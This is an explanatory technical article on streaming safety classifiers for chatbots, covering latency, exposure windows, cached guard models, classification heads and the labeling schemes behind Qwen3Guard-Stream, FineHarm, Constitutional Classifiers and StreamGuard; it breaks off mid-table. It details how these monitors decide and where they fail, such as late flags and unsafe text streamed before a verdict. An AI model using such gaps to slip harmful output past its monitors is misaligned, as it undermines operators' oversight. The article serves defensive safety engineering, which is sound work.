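# Streaming and lightweight safety classifiers for sub-second AI pipelines

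## What are fast safety classifiers, and why does their timing matter?

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots and voice assistants use safety classifiers alongside the language model that talks to users, because training that model to refuse harmful requests reduces harmful answers but does not eliminate them. Many classifiers are themselves language models, usually smaller than the model they check, and researchers call them guard models or guardrails. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes guard models that label user prompts and model responses as safe, controversial or unsafe, and that name the kind of harm, such as violence, self-harm or the leaking of personal data. The operator of the service decides whether to block a flagged answer, have the model write another one, or send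 the case to a human reviewer.

Fast safety classifiers return a result during the conversation, often in well under a second. They exist because chatbots now show an answer as they generate it, which leaves very little time to check it.

### Tokens and streaming

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. According to OpenAI, an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 300-token answer is about 225 words long. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a long answer takes several seconds to produce.

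The operator can wait for the last token and send the whole answer at once, or stream it, sending each piece as soon as it is generated. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses* shows a one-line joke arriving in twelve pieces, ten of them whole words and two of them punctuation. The guide also warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate for safety. Streaming is also common outside text chat. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for models that handle both images and text, lists voice chat and agentic generation among the uses of streaming.

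Engineers describe the speed of a streamed answer with two numbers. Time to first token, as NVIDIA's *Metrics* defines it, runs from the moment the user submits a query to the moment the first token arrives, and it generally includes queuing, the processing of the prompt and the network. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that:

time per output token = (total time − time to first token) / (number of output tokens − 1)

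The formula subtracts one token because time to first token already includes the wait for the first one. Not all measuring tools do this, so their figures may not be comparable. Without streaming, all the tokens arrive together, so time to first token equals the total time, as Gaikwad (2026) points out in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a working draft for the body that writes internet standards.

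### Holding back or exposing

Suppose a model writes a 300-token answer at 50 tokens a second, so its time per output token is 20 milliseconds. The first token takes 0.3 seconds. The answer first becomes unsafe at the 60th token, called the onset, and everything after that is unsafe too. The operator runs a full-response check, a single check on the completed answer, which takes 0.2 seconds.

| Seconds after the request | Event | If the operator holds the answer back | If the operator streams it at once |
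|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | First token | The user sees nothing | The user sees the first word |
| 1.48 | Token 60, the onset | The user sees nothing | Unsafe text starts to appear |
| 6.28 | Token 300, the end | The user sees nothing | The user has the whole answer |
| 6.48 | The check returns "unsafe" | The user sees a refusal | The operator can only withdraw the text |

Holding back an answer until the verdict keeps unsafe text off the screen, but the operator has to do this for every answer because it can't know in advance which ones will be unsafe. Somebody who asked for a soup recipe then waits 6.48 seconds for the first word instead of 0.3. Streaming immediately avoids this wait but lets 241 unsafe tokens, about 180 words, reach the user before the verdict. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice and calls the interval before the verdict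 an exposure window. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the operator also pays to generate text that it should have cut off.

A stream of 50 tokens a second delivers about 2,250 words a minute, faster than anyone reads, so quickly withdrawing the text could remove much of it before a casual reader sees it. Withdrawal does not help against a user who set out to extract dangerous instructions and is recording the stream.

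Developers who use commercial services face this choice directly. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, they can request safety scores with a generated answer, but when the answer streams, the scores arrive only once the full output is available. The guide also tells developers to review the results before showing the output, which removes most of the benefit of streaming. As a compromise, Amazon Bedrock's guardrails by default hold back one or more pieces of the response, scan them and then release them. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* notes that this adds some delay.

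### Judging earlier and judging more cheaply

One way out of the dilemma is to classify the answer before it is finished. A streaming classifier evaluates a prefix, the part of the response generated so far. If it flagged the example at token 80 and the operator stopped generation there, the exposure would be about 20 tokens instead of 241. The operator can also briefly hold each chunk of text, such as a sentence, until the classifier has passed it. The user then waits at the start for one sentence instead of the whole answer.

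The other way is to spend less computation on each verdict. Several methods do this:

- The operator can use a small guard model in place of a large one.
- A classification head, a small layer that turns a model's internal numbers into a score, saves the guard model from having to write out its verdict as text.
- A native guardrail goes further and reads the internal numbers, or hidden states, of the very model it is checking, so that no second language model has to run.
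- With early exit, the classifier ends its own computation at an intermediate layer once it is confident (the monitored model's answer carries on as before).
- In a cascade, a cheap check covers all traffic and passes only flagged or uncertain cases to a costlier one.

A faster verdict alone does little to shorten the wait for the 300-token answer, because nearly all of the delay comes from generation. Even an instant check would leave the user waiting 6.28 seconds for a held-back response. Speed starts to matter when the operator wants many verdicts per answer. Yu and colleagues describe a check by its schedule, the list of points at which the guard model runs. A full-response check has one point, and a token-by-token check has one for every token, here 300. At 0.2 seconds each, 300 separate verdicts would take a minute of computation for an answer that takes six seconds to write, so the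 classifier would fall far behind unless it could reuse its earlier work. Checking once per sentence is much easier to sustain. With 20-token sentences, there are 15 verdicts, and each takes half as long as the model needs to write the next sentence.

When a classifier judges and how much compute it uses per verdict are separate choices, and published systems combine them differently. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a classifier of 0.4 billion parameters on complete responses, so it uses little compute but judges late. Yu and colleagues got earlier verdicts by running GPT-5.5, a large commercial model, over answers that grew sentence by sentence, which takes a lot of compute. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming model in the Qwen Team's Qwen3Guard family, scores every token and comes in a version with only 0.6 billion parameters.

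### Prompts and responses

Operators use prompt checks to classify what the user wrote and response checks to classify what the model wrote, often with the same guard model. Kavumba and colleagues observe that the two checks work under different conditions. The prompt is complete when it arrives, but a check on a streamed response has to work with whatever the model has written so far. According to Gaikwad, input filters lengthen the time to first token, while output filters lengthen the total time.

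A prompt alone does not determine whether the response will be harmful. FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt–response pairs that Li and colleagues assembled, contains 160 harmful responses to prompts with no harmful intent and 6,091 harmless responses to harmful prompts, roughly a third of all responses to such prompts. An operator that checked only prompts would miss the 160 harmful responses and unnecessarily block the 6,091 harmless ones. Some of the harmful responses came from a model without the usual safety training, so these proportions do not show how common each mismatch is in real traffic, but they do show that both occur.

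The missing text makes the response check harder. One answer that Li and colleagues quote begins by calling poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, but after the word "However" it becomes a step-by-step guide to poaching. Before that word, the correct label is "safe", and an honest article about poaching could open with the same sentences. A classifier that receives the complete answer doesn't face this ambiguity.

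### Counting mistakes

Four measures of accuracy recur in the research on these classifiers, and all of them come from one table of counts. Take 1,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe responses | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right. There are 135 flags and 90 of them are right, so precision is 67%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

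F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.77

Papers often report macro F1, an average of several F1 scores, but they average over different things. Kavumba and colleagues average over test datasets. Li and colleagues average the F1 for harmful responses with the F1 for harmless ones. Their method gives 0.87 on the table above because the classifier does very well on the harmless majority. F1 also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If 1% of responses were unsafe instead of 10%, the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, would see its precision drop to 15% and its F1 to 0.26. Recall and the false positive rate don't change with the share of unsafe responses, so they are the better guide to what users will experience.

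Errors are harder to count for a streaming classifier because it produces a series of scores for one response, and the operator needs a stop rule to turn the series into a decision. Kavumba and colleagues count a response as unsafe after two unsafe verdicts in a row. Every additional verdict is another chance of a false alarm, so Yu and colleagues count a safe response as a false positive if the classifier flags it at any point. Recall also doesn't measure how early a flag comes. A flag on the last token counts as much as a flag where the unsafe content begins, although the user may have read everything by the last token.

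### From finished comments to unfinished answers

The first widely used moderation services classified finished text. Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, launched Perspective in February 2017 with the company's Counter Abuse Technology Team. The service scored online comments by their similarity to comments that people typically consider toxic, as Campus Technology reported in *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments* (2017). It will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI released its Moderation endpoint in August 2022. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a free way for developers to test text for sexual, hateful or violent content, or content that promotes self-harm. Meta's LlamaGuard, a guard model for conversations with AI, came out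 in 2023 and also classified complete texts. In the same year the makers of two open-source toolkits, ProtectAI and GuardrailsAI, began to apply full-text classifiers to answers in progress, treating each prefix as a complete response. Li and colleagues found that a classifier used this way has to process the text again at every step. They also found that it tends to stop harmful answers late, because it learned from complete texts and works best on them. When they published their own streaming monitor in June 2025, they knew of no publicly available model designed for partial text. The Qwen Team described Qwen3Guard-Stream that October in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. In 2026, Kavumba and colleagues published StreamGuard in April, Yu and colleagues published SentGuard in June, and *PGuard*, a native guardrail, came out in November.

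## How can a classifier score a response while it is being written?

Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard, like the chatbots they check, are causal transformers. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a hidden state for every token. A step called attention lets one token's hidden state take in information from other tokens. In a causal transformer, attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the 60th token depends only on tokens 1 to 60.

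In each attention step, the network computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. For token t, it compares the query q_t with the keys k_1 to k_t of all the tokens so far, and then takes a weighted average of their values:

output_t = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_t v_t

(w_1, …, w_t) = softmax(q_t·k_1/√d, …, q_t·k_t/√d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The sum for token 60 does not include token 61, so the result for token 60 stays the same whatever the generator writes next.

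Training and testing are convenient because a single run over a finished response gives a verdict for every prefix, as Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out about their own streaming guard in *HaloGuard 2.0*. During a live conversation, the classifier can keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in a key-value cache. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on the security of such caches, explains that each step then processes only the new token instead of the whole text so far. Chatbots generate their answers with the same technique.

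Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, measured how much memory the cache takes up in the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. The model needs 1,139 MiB for its weights (a MiB is about a megabyte) and another 910 MiB for the cache at 8,191 tokens, the longest text it supports. That is roughly 0.11 MiB per token, or 56 MiB for a 500-token response. All conversations can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache, so the caches for 100 such responses in progress would take up about five times as much memory as the weights.

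### Counting the work

An ordinary full-response classifier keeps nothing from one check to the next. If an operator wants a verdict at every token of a 500-token response, the classifier has to process 1 token, then 2, then 3, and so on up to 500. Counting one token-pass each time a token goes through the network, the total is

1 + 2 + … + 500 = 500 × 501 / 2 = 125,250

Re-reading a 500-token response only every 50 tokens reduces the total number of tokens the classifier processes to 50 + 100 + … + 500 = 2,750. If the classifier caches its state, it processes each token only once.

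| Method | Runs of the classifier | Token-passes | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read everything at every token | 500 | 125,250 | 500 |
| Re-read everything every 50 tokens | 10 | 2,750 | 10 |
| Cached state, one token at a time | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Cached state, eight tokens at a time | 63 | 500 | 500 |

The gap grows with the length of the response. Doubling the response from 500 to 1,000 tokens roughly quadruples the token-passes needed to re-read at every token, to 500,500, but only doubles the number needed with a cache. The prompt adds to the difference because a classifier needs it as context. A 200-token prompt adds 100,000 token-passes if the classifier re-reads it 500 times, 2,000 if it does so ten times, and 200 with a cache.

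Token-passes measure computation, not time. A graphics processor can handle many tokens in parallel within one run, but every run must load the network's weights from memory. Zibakhsh and colleagues note that when a model generates for one user at a time, this loading limits speed and leaves much of the processor's computing capacity idle. Ten long runs may therefore finish sooner than 500 short ones, even with more than five times as many token-passes.

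A classifier with a cache can also process several tokens per run, which reduces the number of runs and still gives a verdict for each token. Qwen's sample code for the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream has an option to send the response in chunks of eight tokens. The guard then runs 63 times for a 500-token response, but the first token of each chunk has to wait for the other seven.

### A score instead of a written label

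Qwen3Guard-Gen, the full-response version of Qwen3Guard, writes its verdict as text. In Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3Guard*, the verdict on a chatbot's refusal to explain bomb-making has three lines, which give the safety label, the category of harm, and the fact that the chatbot refused. Like any other language model, the guard generates this text one token at a time, and each token requires another run of the whole network. If the three lines came to 12 tokens, 500 verdicts would take about 6,000 runs, one after another. The operator could avoid some of these runs by stopping each verdict after the first line.

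A classification head needs no extra runs. StreamGuard's head, as Kavumba and colleagues define it, computes

risk_t = σ(W h_t + b)

where h_t is the hidden state at token t, W and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In a network the size of Qwen3-0.6B, the hidden state has 1,024 entries, so a head of this kind adds 1,025 learned numbers to a network of 0.6 billion. Its cost is negligible, and the score is ready as soon as the token has passed through the last layer.

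A guard that generates its label as text can reason before it decides, and some of these guards can apply a policy that the operator writes into their instructions. A classification head can only choose among the labels its developers trained it on. Lenin and colleagues list three recent guards that accept an operator's policy, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, and all three judge completed responses.

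A guard that writes its labels can also avoid reprocessing earlier text at each check if it is a causal transformer. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which describes a system that checks an answer claim by claim, adds a key-value cache to the guard model for this reason. Some repeated work remains. For example, Qwen3Guard-Gen's template puts several lines of instructions after the conversation, so the guard would have to process those lines again at each check before writing its label.

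The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulates streaming with Qwen3Guard-Gen by resubmitting the whole response so far after every 32 tokens, and compares its running time with that of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Qwen3Guard-Stream's time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response, while Qwen3Guard-Gen's grew much faster. For a 512-token response, resubmitting means processing 4,352 response tokens instead of 512. But Qwen3Guard-Gen also wrote out a label each time, so the test does not isolate the benefit of cached state, and Qwen3Guard-Gen would have been faster with a cache.

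### Why BERT has to start again

Many small text classifiers use the encoder BERT or one of its descendants. These networks are bidirectional, meaning that each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so every new token can change the hidden states of all the tokens before it. The stored keys and values then go out of date, and the network has to process the whole prefix again.

In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) measured how large these changes are by feeding sentences to BERT one token at a time and comparing each token's final hidden state before and after the next token arrived. The average cosine distance, which is 0 if a vector keeps its direction, was between 0.34 and 0.39 across three sets of English sentences. Tokens that arrived later mostly had less effect. In the two sets with longer sentences, the seventh token after a given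 one moved its state by only 0.02 to 0.03. Reusing old states would therefore introduce large errors for the most recent tokens and small errors for earlier ones.

Revising earlier labels is useful for understanding language. In an example from Madureira and colleagues, a reader of "This is the honey" takes "honey" to be the whole noun until the next word turns out to be "bee". A bidirectional network can then correct its representation of "honey", whereas a causal one keeps the old representation and can only use the new word from that point on. This ability is less useful for stopping a chatbot. A causal guard classifies the response so far at every token, so it can classify a prefix as safe at token 59 and unsafe at token 60. Relabelling token 40 at that point would not remove text the user has already seen.

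Developers can still use BERT on a stream if they accept that it must re-read the text as more arrives. Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, tested five models on partial text and found that bidirectional encoders kept most of their quality, though BERT lost more than the others. Training on truncated texts helped, as did waiting for a few more words before answering. *Teaching BERT to Wait* (2022), on detecting hesitations and self-corrections in speech, also trains BERT on both partial and complete sentences and recomputes the output for every prefix.

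Re-reading the response at each check is practical if the encoder is small and the checks are infrequent. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. An encoder with 0.1 billion parameters that re-reads a 500-token response every 50 tokens therefore needs about as much computation as a 0.6-billion-parameter guard that scores every token from cached state (275 billion against 300 billion). The encoder produces 10 verdicts, compared with the guard's 500.

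### Qwen3Guard-Stream from token to verdict

Qwen3Guard-Stream combines a causal transformer, cached state and classification heads. Besides the 0.6-billion-parameter version there are versions with 4 and 8 billion, each built on a Qwen3 language model. Two sets of heads sit on top of the last layer, one for prompts and one for responses. Each set takes the final hidden state h and computes

x = LayerNorm(W_pre h)

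severity = softmax(W_severity x)

category = softmax(W_category x)

LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard range, and the three W's are learned matrices, which differ between prompts and responses. The severity output has three probabilities, for safe, controversial and unsafe. The category output covers eight kinds of harm for responses and adds a ninth for prompts, jailbreak, which is an explicit attempt to override the chatbot's instructions.

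A conversation passes through the system as follows:

1. The operator's software sends the prompt to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. The guard processes it in one run, and the prompt heads give their verdict at the last token.
2. If the software lets the conversation continue, the chatbot writes a token. The software forwards the token's ID, its number in the vocabulary, to the guard.
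3. The guard processes that one token with the help of the cache, and adds the token's own keys and values to it.
4. The response heads turn the new hidden state into a severity and a category.
5. The software applies the stop rule. In the Qwen Team's tests, two consecutive tokens had to be unsafe or controversial, and the second of them set the category for the whole response.

The guard can score one token while the chatbot is writing the next. Lenin and colleagues point out that this slows the conversation only if the guard takes longer to score a token than the chatbot takes to write one.

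The Qwen Team trained the prompt heads on the last token of each prompt and the response heads on every token of each response. It derived the response token labels automatically from labels on whole responses. The "controversial" label covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or that different applications' policies may treat differently. The team gave this label to training examples on which a stricter and a more lenient model disagreed, so it is not simply a milder form of "unsafe".

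The operator decides what "controversial" means in practice. The strict reading counts it as unsafe and the loose reading counts it as safe. The choice can change when a response stops, as in this invented sequence with the two-in-a-row rule:

| Token | Guard's label | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Safe | Continue | Continue |
| 59 | Controversial | First unsafe verdict | Continue |
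| 60 | Controversial | Second in a row, stop | Continue |
| 61 | Unsafe | | First unsafe verdict |
| 62 | Unsafe | | Second in a row, stop |

If the guard had never gone beyond "controversial", the loose reading would have let the whole response through.

On the Qwen Team's English benchmarks, the choice between the strict and loose readings affected scores much more for prompts than for responses. With the 4B model, switching from strict to loose raised F1 on OpenAI's moderation prompts from 70.0 to 81.2 but lowered it on the Aegis prompts from 85.9 to 75.5, because the two datasets' labellers had different thresholds for unsafe content. On the seven response datasets, scores under the two readings never differed by more than 3.3 points.

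The software around the guard can also change its behaviour. Mozilla.ai offers the model in its any-guardrail library, and the documentation page *Qwen3Guard-Stream* describes a strict setting as the default. The library feeds in a finished response token by token and reports the worst severity it finds, so a single controversial token is enough to fail the response. Under the Qwen Team's rule, one such token would have no effect. The library is therefore likely to produce more false positives than the team's published results suggest.

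### When guard and chatbot use different tokens

Qwen3Guard-Stream takes token IDs as input, and the same ID stands for different text in different model families. Qwen therefore recommends the guard for chatbots that share Qwen3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With any other chatbot, the operator has to convert the output to text, split it into Qwen3's tokens and feed them to the guard one at a time.

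Doing this on a stream is awkward because the right split can depend on text that has not arrived yet. Suppose a chatbot writes "un" and then "safe", but the guard's vocabulary has "unsafe" as a single token. If the software forwards "un" immediately, the guard stores keys and values for a token that would not exist in a normal split of the finished word. The software then has three options:

- It can hold back each word until the next one begins, which delays the verdict slightly.
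- It can delete the last entries from the cache and process the word again.
- It can leave the unusual split in place, although the guard rarely saw such splits in training.

The first two options keep the cache valid. *Mirage* explains that a cache only works when the sequence of tokens is identical from the start, so changing one token makes everything stored after it unusable.

A token can end partway through a character, because computers store an emoji or a Chinese character as several bytes. When Kavumba and colleagues compared guards with different tokenizers, they extended each response by one Qwen token at a time, converted the result to text for the other guards, and skipped any prefix that ended in an incomplete character. In a live system, the guard would have to wait for the rest of the character.

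Passing token IDs to the guard is safer than passing text, even if both models use the same tokenizer. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that converting tokens to text and back does not always restore the original IDs. Ordinary text usually survives the round trip, but special markers, such as the one that opens a new message, may not. Once a marker has become plain text, the tokenizer can split it into several ordinary tokens, and the guard then receives a different sequence from the one the chatbot produced.

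## What should a classifier learn to predict from an unfinished response?

A classifier learns from labeled examples. Developers label a complete response by whether it is harmful, but the right label for a prefix depends on what they want to know. For example, if a response turns into a guide to poaching but its first sentence contains nothing harmful, a developer could defend labeling that sentence as harmless or as part of a harmful response.

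Developers can avoid the question by training a classifier on complete responses and running it on prefixes, but this greatly increased false positives when Li and colleagues tried it with Qwen2.5 models. Their 7-billion-parameter classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it scored them whole and 36.8% when it scored them one prefix at a time, even though the prefix test flagged a response only after ten harmful verdicts, each with a score of at least 0.9. The 1.5-billion-parameter version's false-positive rate rose from 1.9% to 20.8%.

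Some of this increase comes from the number of verdicts, and much of the rest probably comes from training. The classifier learned to predict a verdict from the last hidden state of a finished text, so it never learned what to output halfway through a sentence. Training on prefixes fixes this, but every prefix then needs a label.

Published classifiers use four kinds of label. This table applies them to the poaching answer, with invented values:

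| Text so far ends with | Harmful word? | Past the onset? | Final label | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Poaching is illegal" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| "However," | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "here is a step-by-step guide" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A verb in the first instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

### Marking harmful words

Li and colleagues created the FineHarm dataset to get a label for every word. They started with about 43,600 responses, most of them from an existing safety dataset called WildGuard. To get more harmful ones, they used a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training, and three moderation services voted on whether each new response was harmful. The team then worked down to single words:

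1. A language model split each response into sentences and labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless.
2. The team kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it had none.
3. In the harmful sentences, the team marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. All other words counted as harmless.

One prompt in the dataset asks for a sorted list of numbers, a poem about the ocean, instructions for breaking into somebody's email, and a breakfast recipe. In the response, the email instructions are labeled harmful, but the poem and the recipe are not. About a third of the words in harmful responses to harmful prompts are labeled harmful.

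The second step seems to have removed 45% of the harmless responses but only 9% of the harmful ones. It discarded a harmless response if the language model flagged any of its sentences, so the discarded texts probably included many borderline cases, which a classifier most needs in its training data. The test set comes from the same filtered pool, so it lacks them too.

Li and colleagues had tried two other ways to find the harmful words. The first marked words whose likelihood differed greatly between a safety-trained model and its uncensored counterpart. The second had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the response became harmless, then marked the deleted words. The team read through the results and found neither method reliable. A classifier trained on the labels reached a macro F1 of 0.90 with the first method and 0.93 with the second, compared with 0.98 with the part-of-speech labels. These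 scores measure verdicts on whole responses, so they do not show that the part-of-speech method marks the right words.

The team trained its Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) on these labels. SCM has a token scorer, which gives each token i a score c_i, and during training also a whole-response scorer, which gives a single score c_whole from the last hidden state. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

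L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_whole + β L_logic

L_token compares the token scores with the word labels, and L_whole compares c_whole with the label of the response. Both use binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no questions. For a label y of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability p, it is

BCE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is near zero if p is close to y and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong answer. The third loss expresses the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token:

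L_logic = −log(1 − c_whole + c_whole × c_max)

Here c_max is the highest token score in the response. If c_whole is 0.9 and c_max is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If c_max is 0.9 instead, the loss falls to 0.09. The developers discard the whole-response scorer after training. By then, the token scorer has learned partly from labels that depend on the rest of the response.

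Li and colleagues also want every token in a harmless response to count as harmless, but the logic loss hardly enforces this. With c_whole at 0.1 and c_max at 0.9, the loss is only 0.01. This loss can push token scores up but never down, so only the word labels directly train the token scorer to give low scores. That may explain why the team saw frequent false alarms when they set α to 0, which removes the word labels from training. They concluded that response labels alone are not enough, but the experiment is only weak evidence about other ways of using response labels.

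Word labels depend on text the classifier has not seen yet. The language model judged each sentence as a whole, so a noun near the start of a harmful sentence is labeled harmful even when nothing harmful has appeared yet. Li and colleagues acknowledge that parts of speech cannot capture everything that makes a text harmful. Because the harmful words are scattered among harmless ones, SCM also has to count flagged tokens before it stops a response.

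### Finding the onset

An operator who wants to cut off a harmful answer mainly needs to know where the harm begins. Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers therefore looked for the first unsafe token in each harmful response. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, human annotators rarely agree on the exact token, so the team automated the search with two tests.

In the first test, several language models each continue the prefix to the end of a response, and Qwen3Guard-Gen labels the results. A prefix fails if at least 85% of its continuations are unsafe or controversial, a threshold that matched human labels well in pilot experiments. In the second test, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges each failed prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what comes next. The onset is the first token at which both tests find the text unsafe. Tokens before the onset are labeled safe, and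 tokens from the onset on get the label of the whole response.

With invented results for 20 continuations per prefix, the labels for the poaching answer might come out like this:

| Prefix ends with | Unsafe continuations | Judge's verdict on the prefix alone | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Poaching is illegal" | 2 of 20 | Not needed | Safe |
| "here is a step-by-step guide" | 18 of 20 | Safe | Safe |
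| The first instruction | 19 of 20 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A closing reminder about the law | Not needed | Not needed | Unsafe |

The second row shows why the team added the judge. Language models often continue harmless text in a harmful direction, so the share of unsafe continuations can overstate the harm in the prefix.

For a response of T tokens, the training loss is

L_response = (1/T) × Σ_t (L_severity,t + L_category,t)

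Both parts are cross-entropy losses, which extend the yes-or-no formula to several classes. The category loss applies only to tokens labeled unsafe or controversial, since safe text has no category of harm.

Onset labels would mark the breakfast recipe after FineHarm's email instructions as unsafe too. This doesn't matter if the operator stops generation at the onset, because the recipe then never appears. The bigger problem is that the labels switch from entirely safe to entirely unsafe between one token and the next, although a text usually becomes harmful over several words and human annotators cannot agree on where. For its timing test, the Qwen Team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence instead of the first unsafe token, and still had to discard responses on which they disagreed.

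The search is also expensive. With 20 continuations per prefix, a 300-token response could require up to 6,000 of them.

### Giving every prefix the final label

Anthropic's developers needed no labels below the level of the response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A set of written rules, the constitution, lists permitted and forbidden content, and a language model generates harmful and harmless training examples from it. The output classifier then has to predict the label y of the complete response from every prefix:

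L = λ L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

The score p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The team kept it as a regulariser, which helps prevent the network from fitting its training examples too closely.

Under this scheme the poaching answer counts as harmful from its first word. Kavumba and colleagues object that it labels generic openings such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe response. That is true of each label, but the classifier sees the same opening in many responses. Suppose a share q of the training responses that begin with "The" are harmful. The average loss at that first word is

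−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. The classifier therefore learns to output the proportion of such responses that turn out to be harmful, and does not treat "The" as unsafe in itself.

This proportion can still be misleading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, considers a harmless opening shared by one harmful and one harmless response. Training pushes the opening's score to 0.5, although it should be near 0. If half of all training responses are harmful, the opening word "The" also gets a score of about 0.5, even if only one response in a thousand is harmful in the live service. A high threshold keeps the classifier from stopping responses at such openings. Long openings are harder to handle because most occur only once in the training data. No second example balances the label, and a large network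 may memorise it.

Sharma and colleagues adapted training to streaming by using the running maximum, which is the highest score so far. It matters more than the current score because an operator cannot take back a decision to stop. If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Training on it penalizes an early false alarm again at every later token. But only the highest-scoring token then receives a correction, which can make training unstable, so the team began with the individual scores and gradually shifted to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

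Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss itself. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden states of the monitored model, and gave each position t a weight that depends on how harmful the probe currently considers the text:

L = Σ_t w_t × BCE(y, σ(z_t))

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the raw score passed to σ, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how much more weight high scores receive. Suppose a harmful response has raw scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, and τ is 1, as in the team's experiments. The weights are roughly 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the low scores on the harmless opening add almost nothing to the loss, which totals 0.06. With equal weights it would be 2.7. If the response were harmless, the score of 3 would be a false alarm, and the weighted loss would be 3.0.

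The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score and wait for evidence of harm, while the loss still penalizes false alarms heavily. In the team's tests on recorded attacks, the weighting and the averaging each reduced the share that succeeded, and combining them worked best. The labels are the same as in the 2025 paper, but the new loss no longer requires the probe to forecast harm at every token, so Anthropic in effect moved from predicting harm towards detecting it.

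### Estimating the expected harm

StreamGuard's developers kept the forecast and changed the labels. For a prompt x and a prefix y_≤t, the classifier learns the value function

V(x, y_≤t) = E[J(x, y_≤t + continuation)]

J is a judge that scores a completed response from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and E is the average over all plausible continuations. Nobody can list them all, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate the average from a sample of M:

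v_t = (J_1 + J_2 + … + J_M) / M

In the main experiments M is 16. Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models each write four continuations, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model acts as the judge. Suppose the poaching answer has just reached "However," and the judge gives these invented scores:

| Model that wrote the continuations | Judge's scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.8 |
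| Llama 3 70B | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.7 |

The total is 6.4, so the target is 6.4 / 16 = 0.40. By default, StreamGuard flags a prefix that scores above 0.5, so a classifier that had learned this target perfectly would let the response continue. The actual response did turn into a guide to poaching, but its label affects the target only at the last token, where it replaces the average.

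The loss is again binary cross-entropy, averaged over the labelled positions, with v_t replacing the 0 or 1 label. It is smallest when the classifier outputs v_t.

StreamGuard and the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers both aim to predict the probability of future harm, but StreamGuard's training targets are much less noisy. StreamGuard averages labels over M sampled continuations of a prefix. Using a training response's final label is equivalent to setting M = 1, because the response is one sampled continuation of each of its prefixes. If 40% of a prefix's continuations are harmful, a single yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of 0.49 around the true value of 0.40, compared with 0.12 for the mean of 16 independent labels. StreamGuard's targets also depend on which models write the continuations, whereas final labels depend on which models wrote the training data.

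The team also tried other ways of combining the 16 scores. On a set of unsafe responses, the team counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. It measured false positives on harmless responses that share much of their vocabulary with unsafe requests.

| Target | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed | False positive rate |
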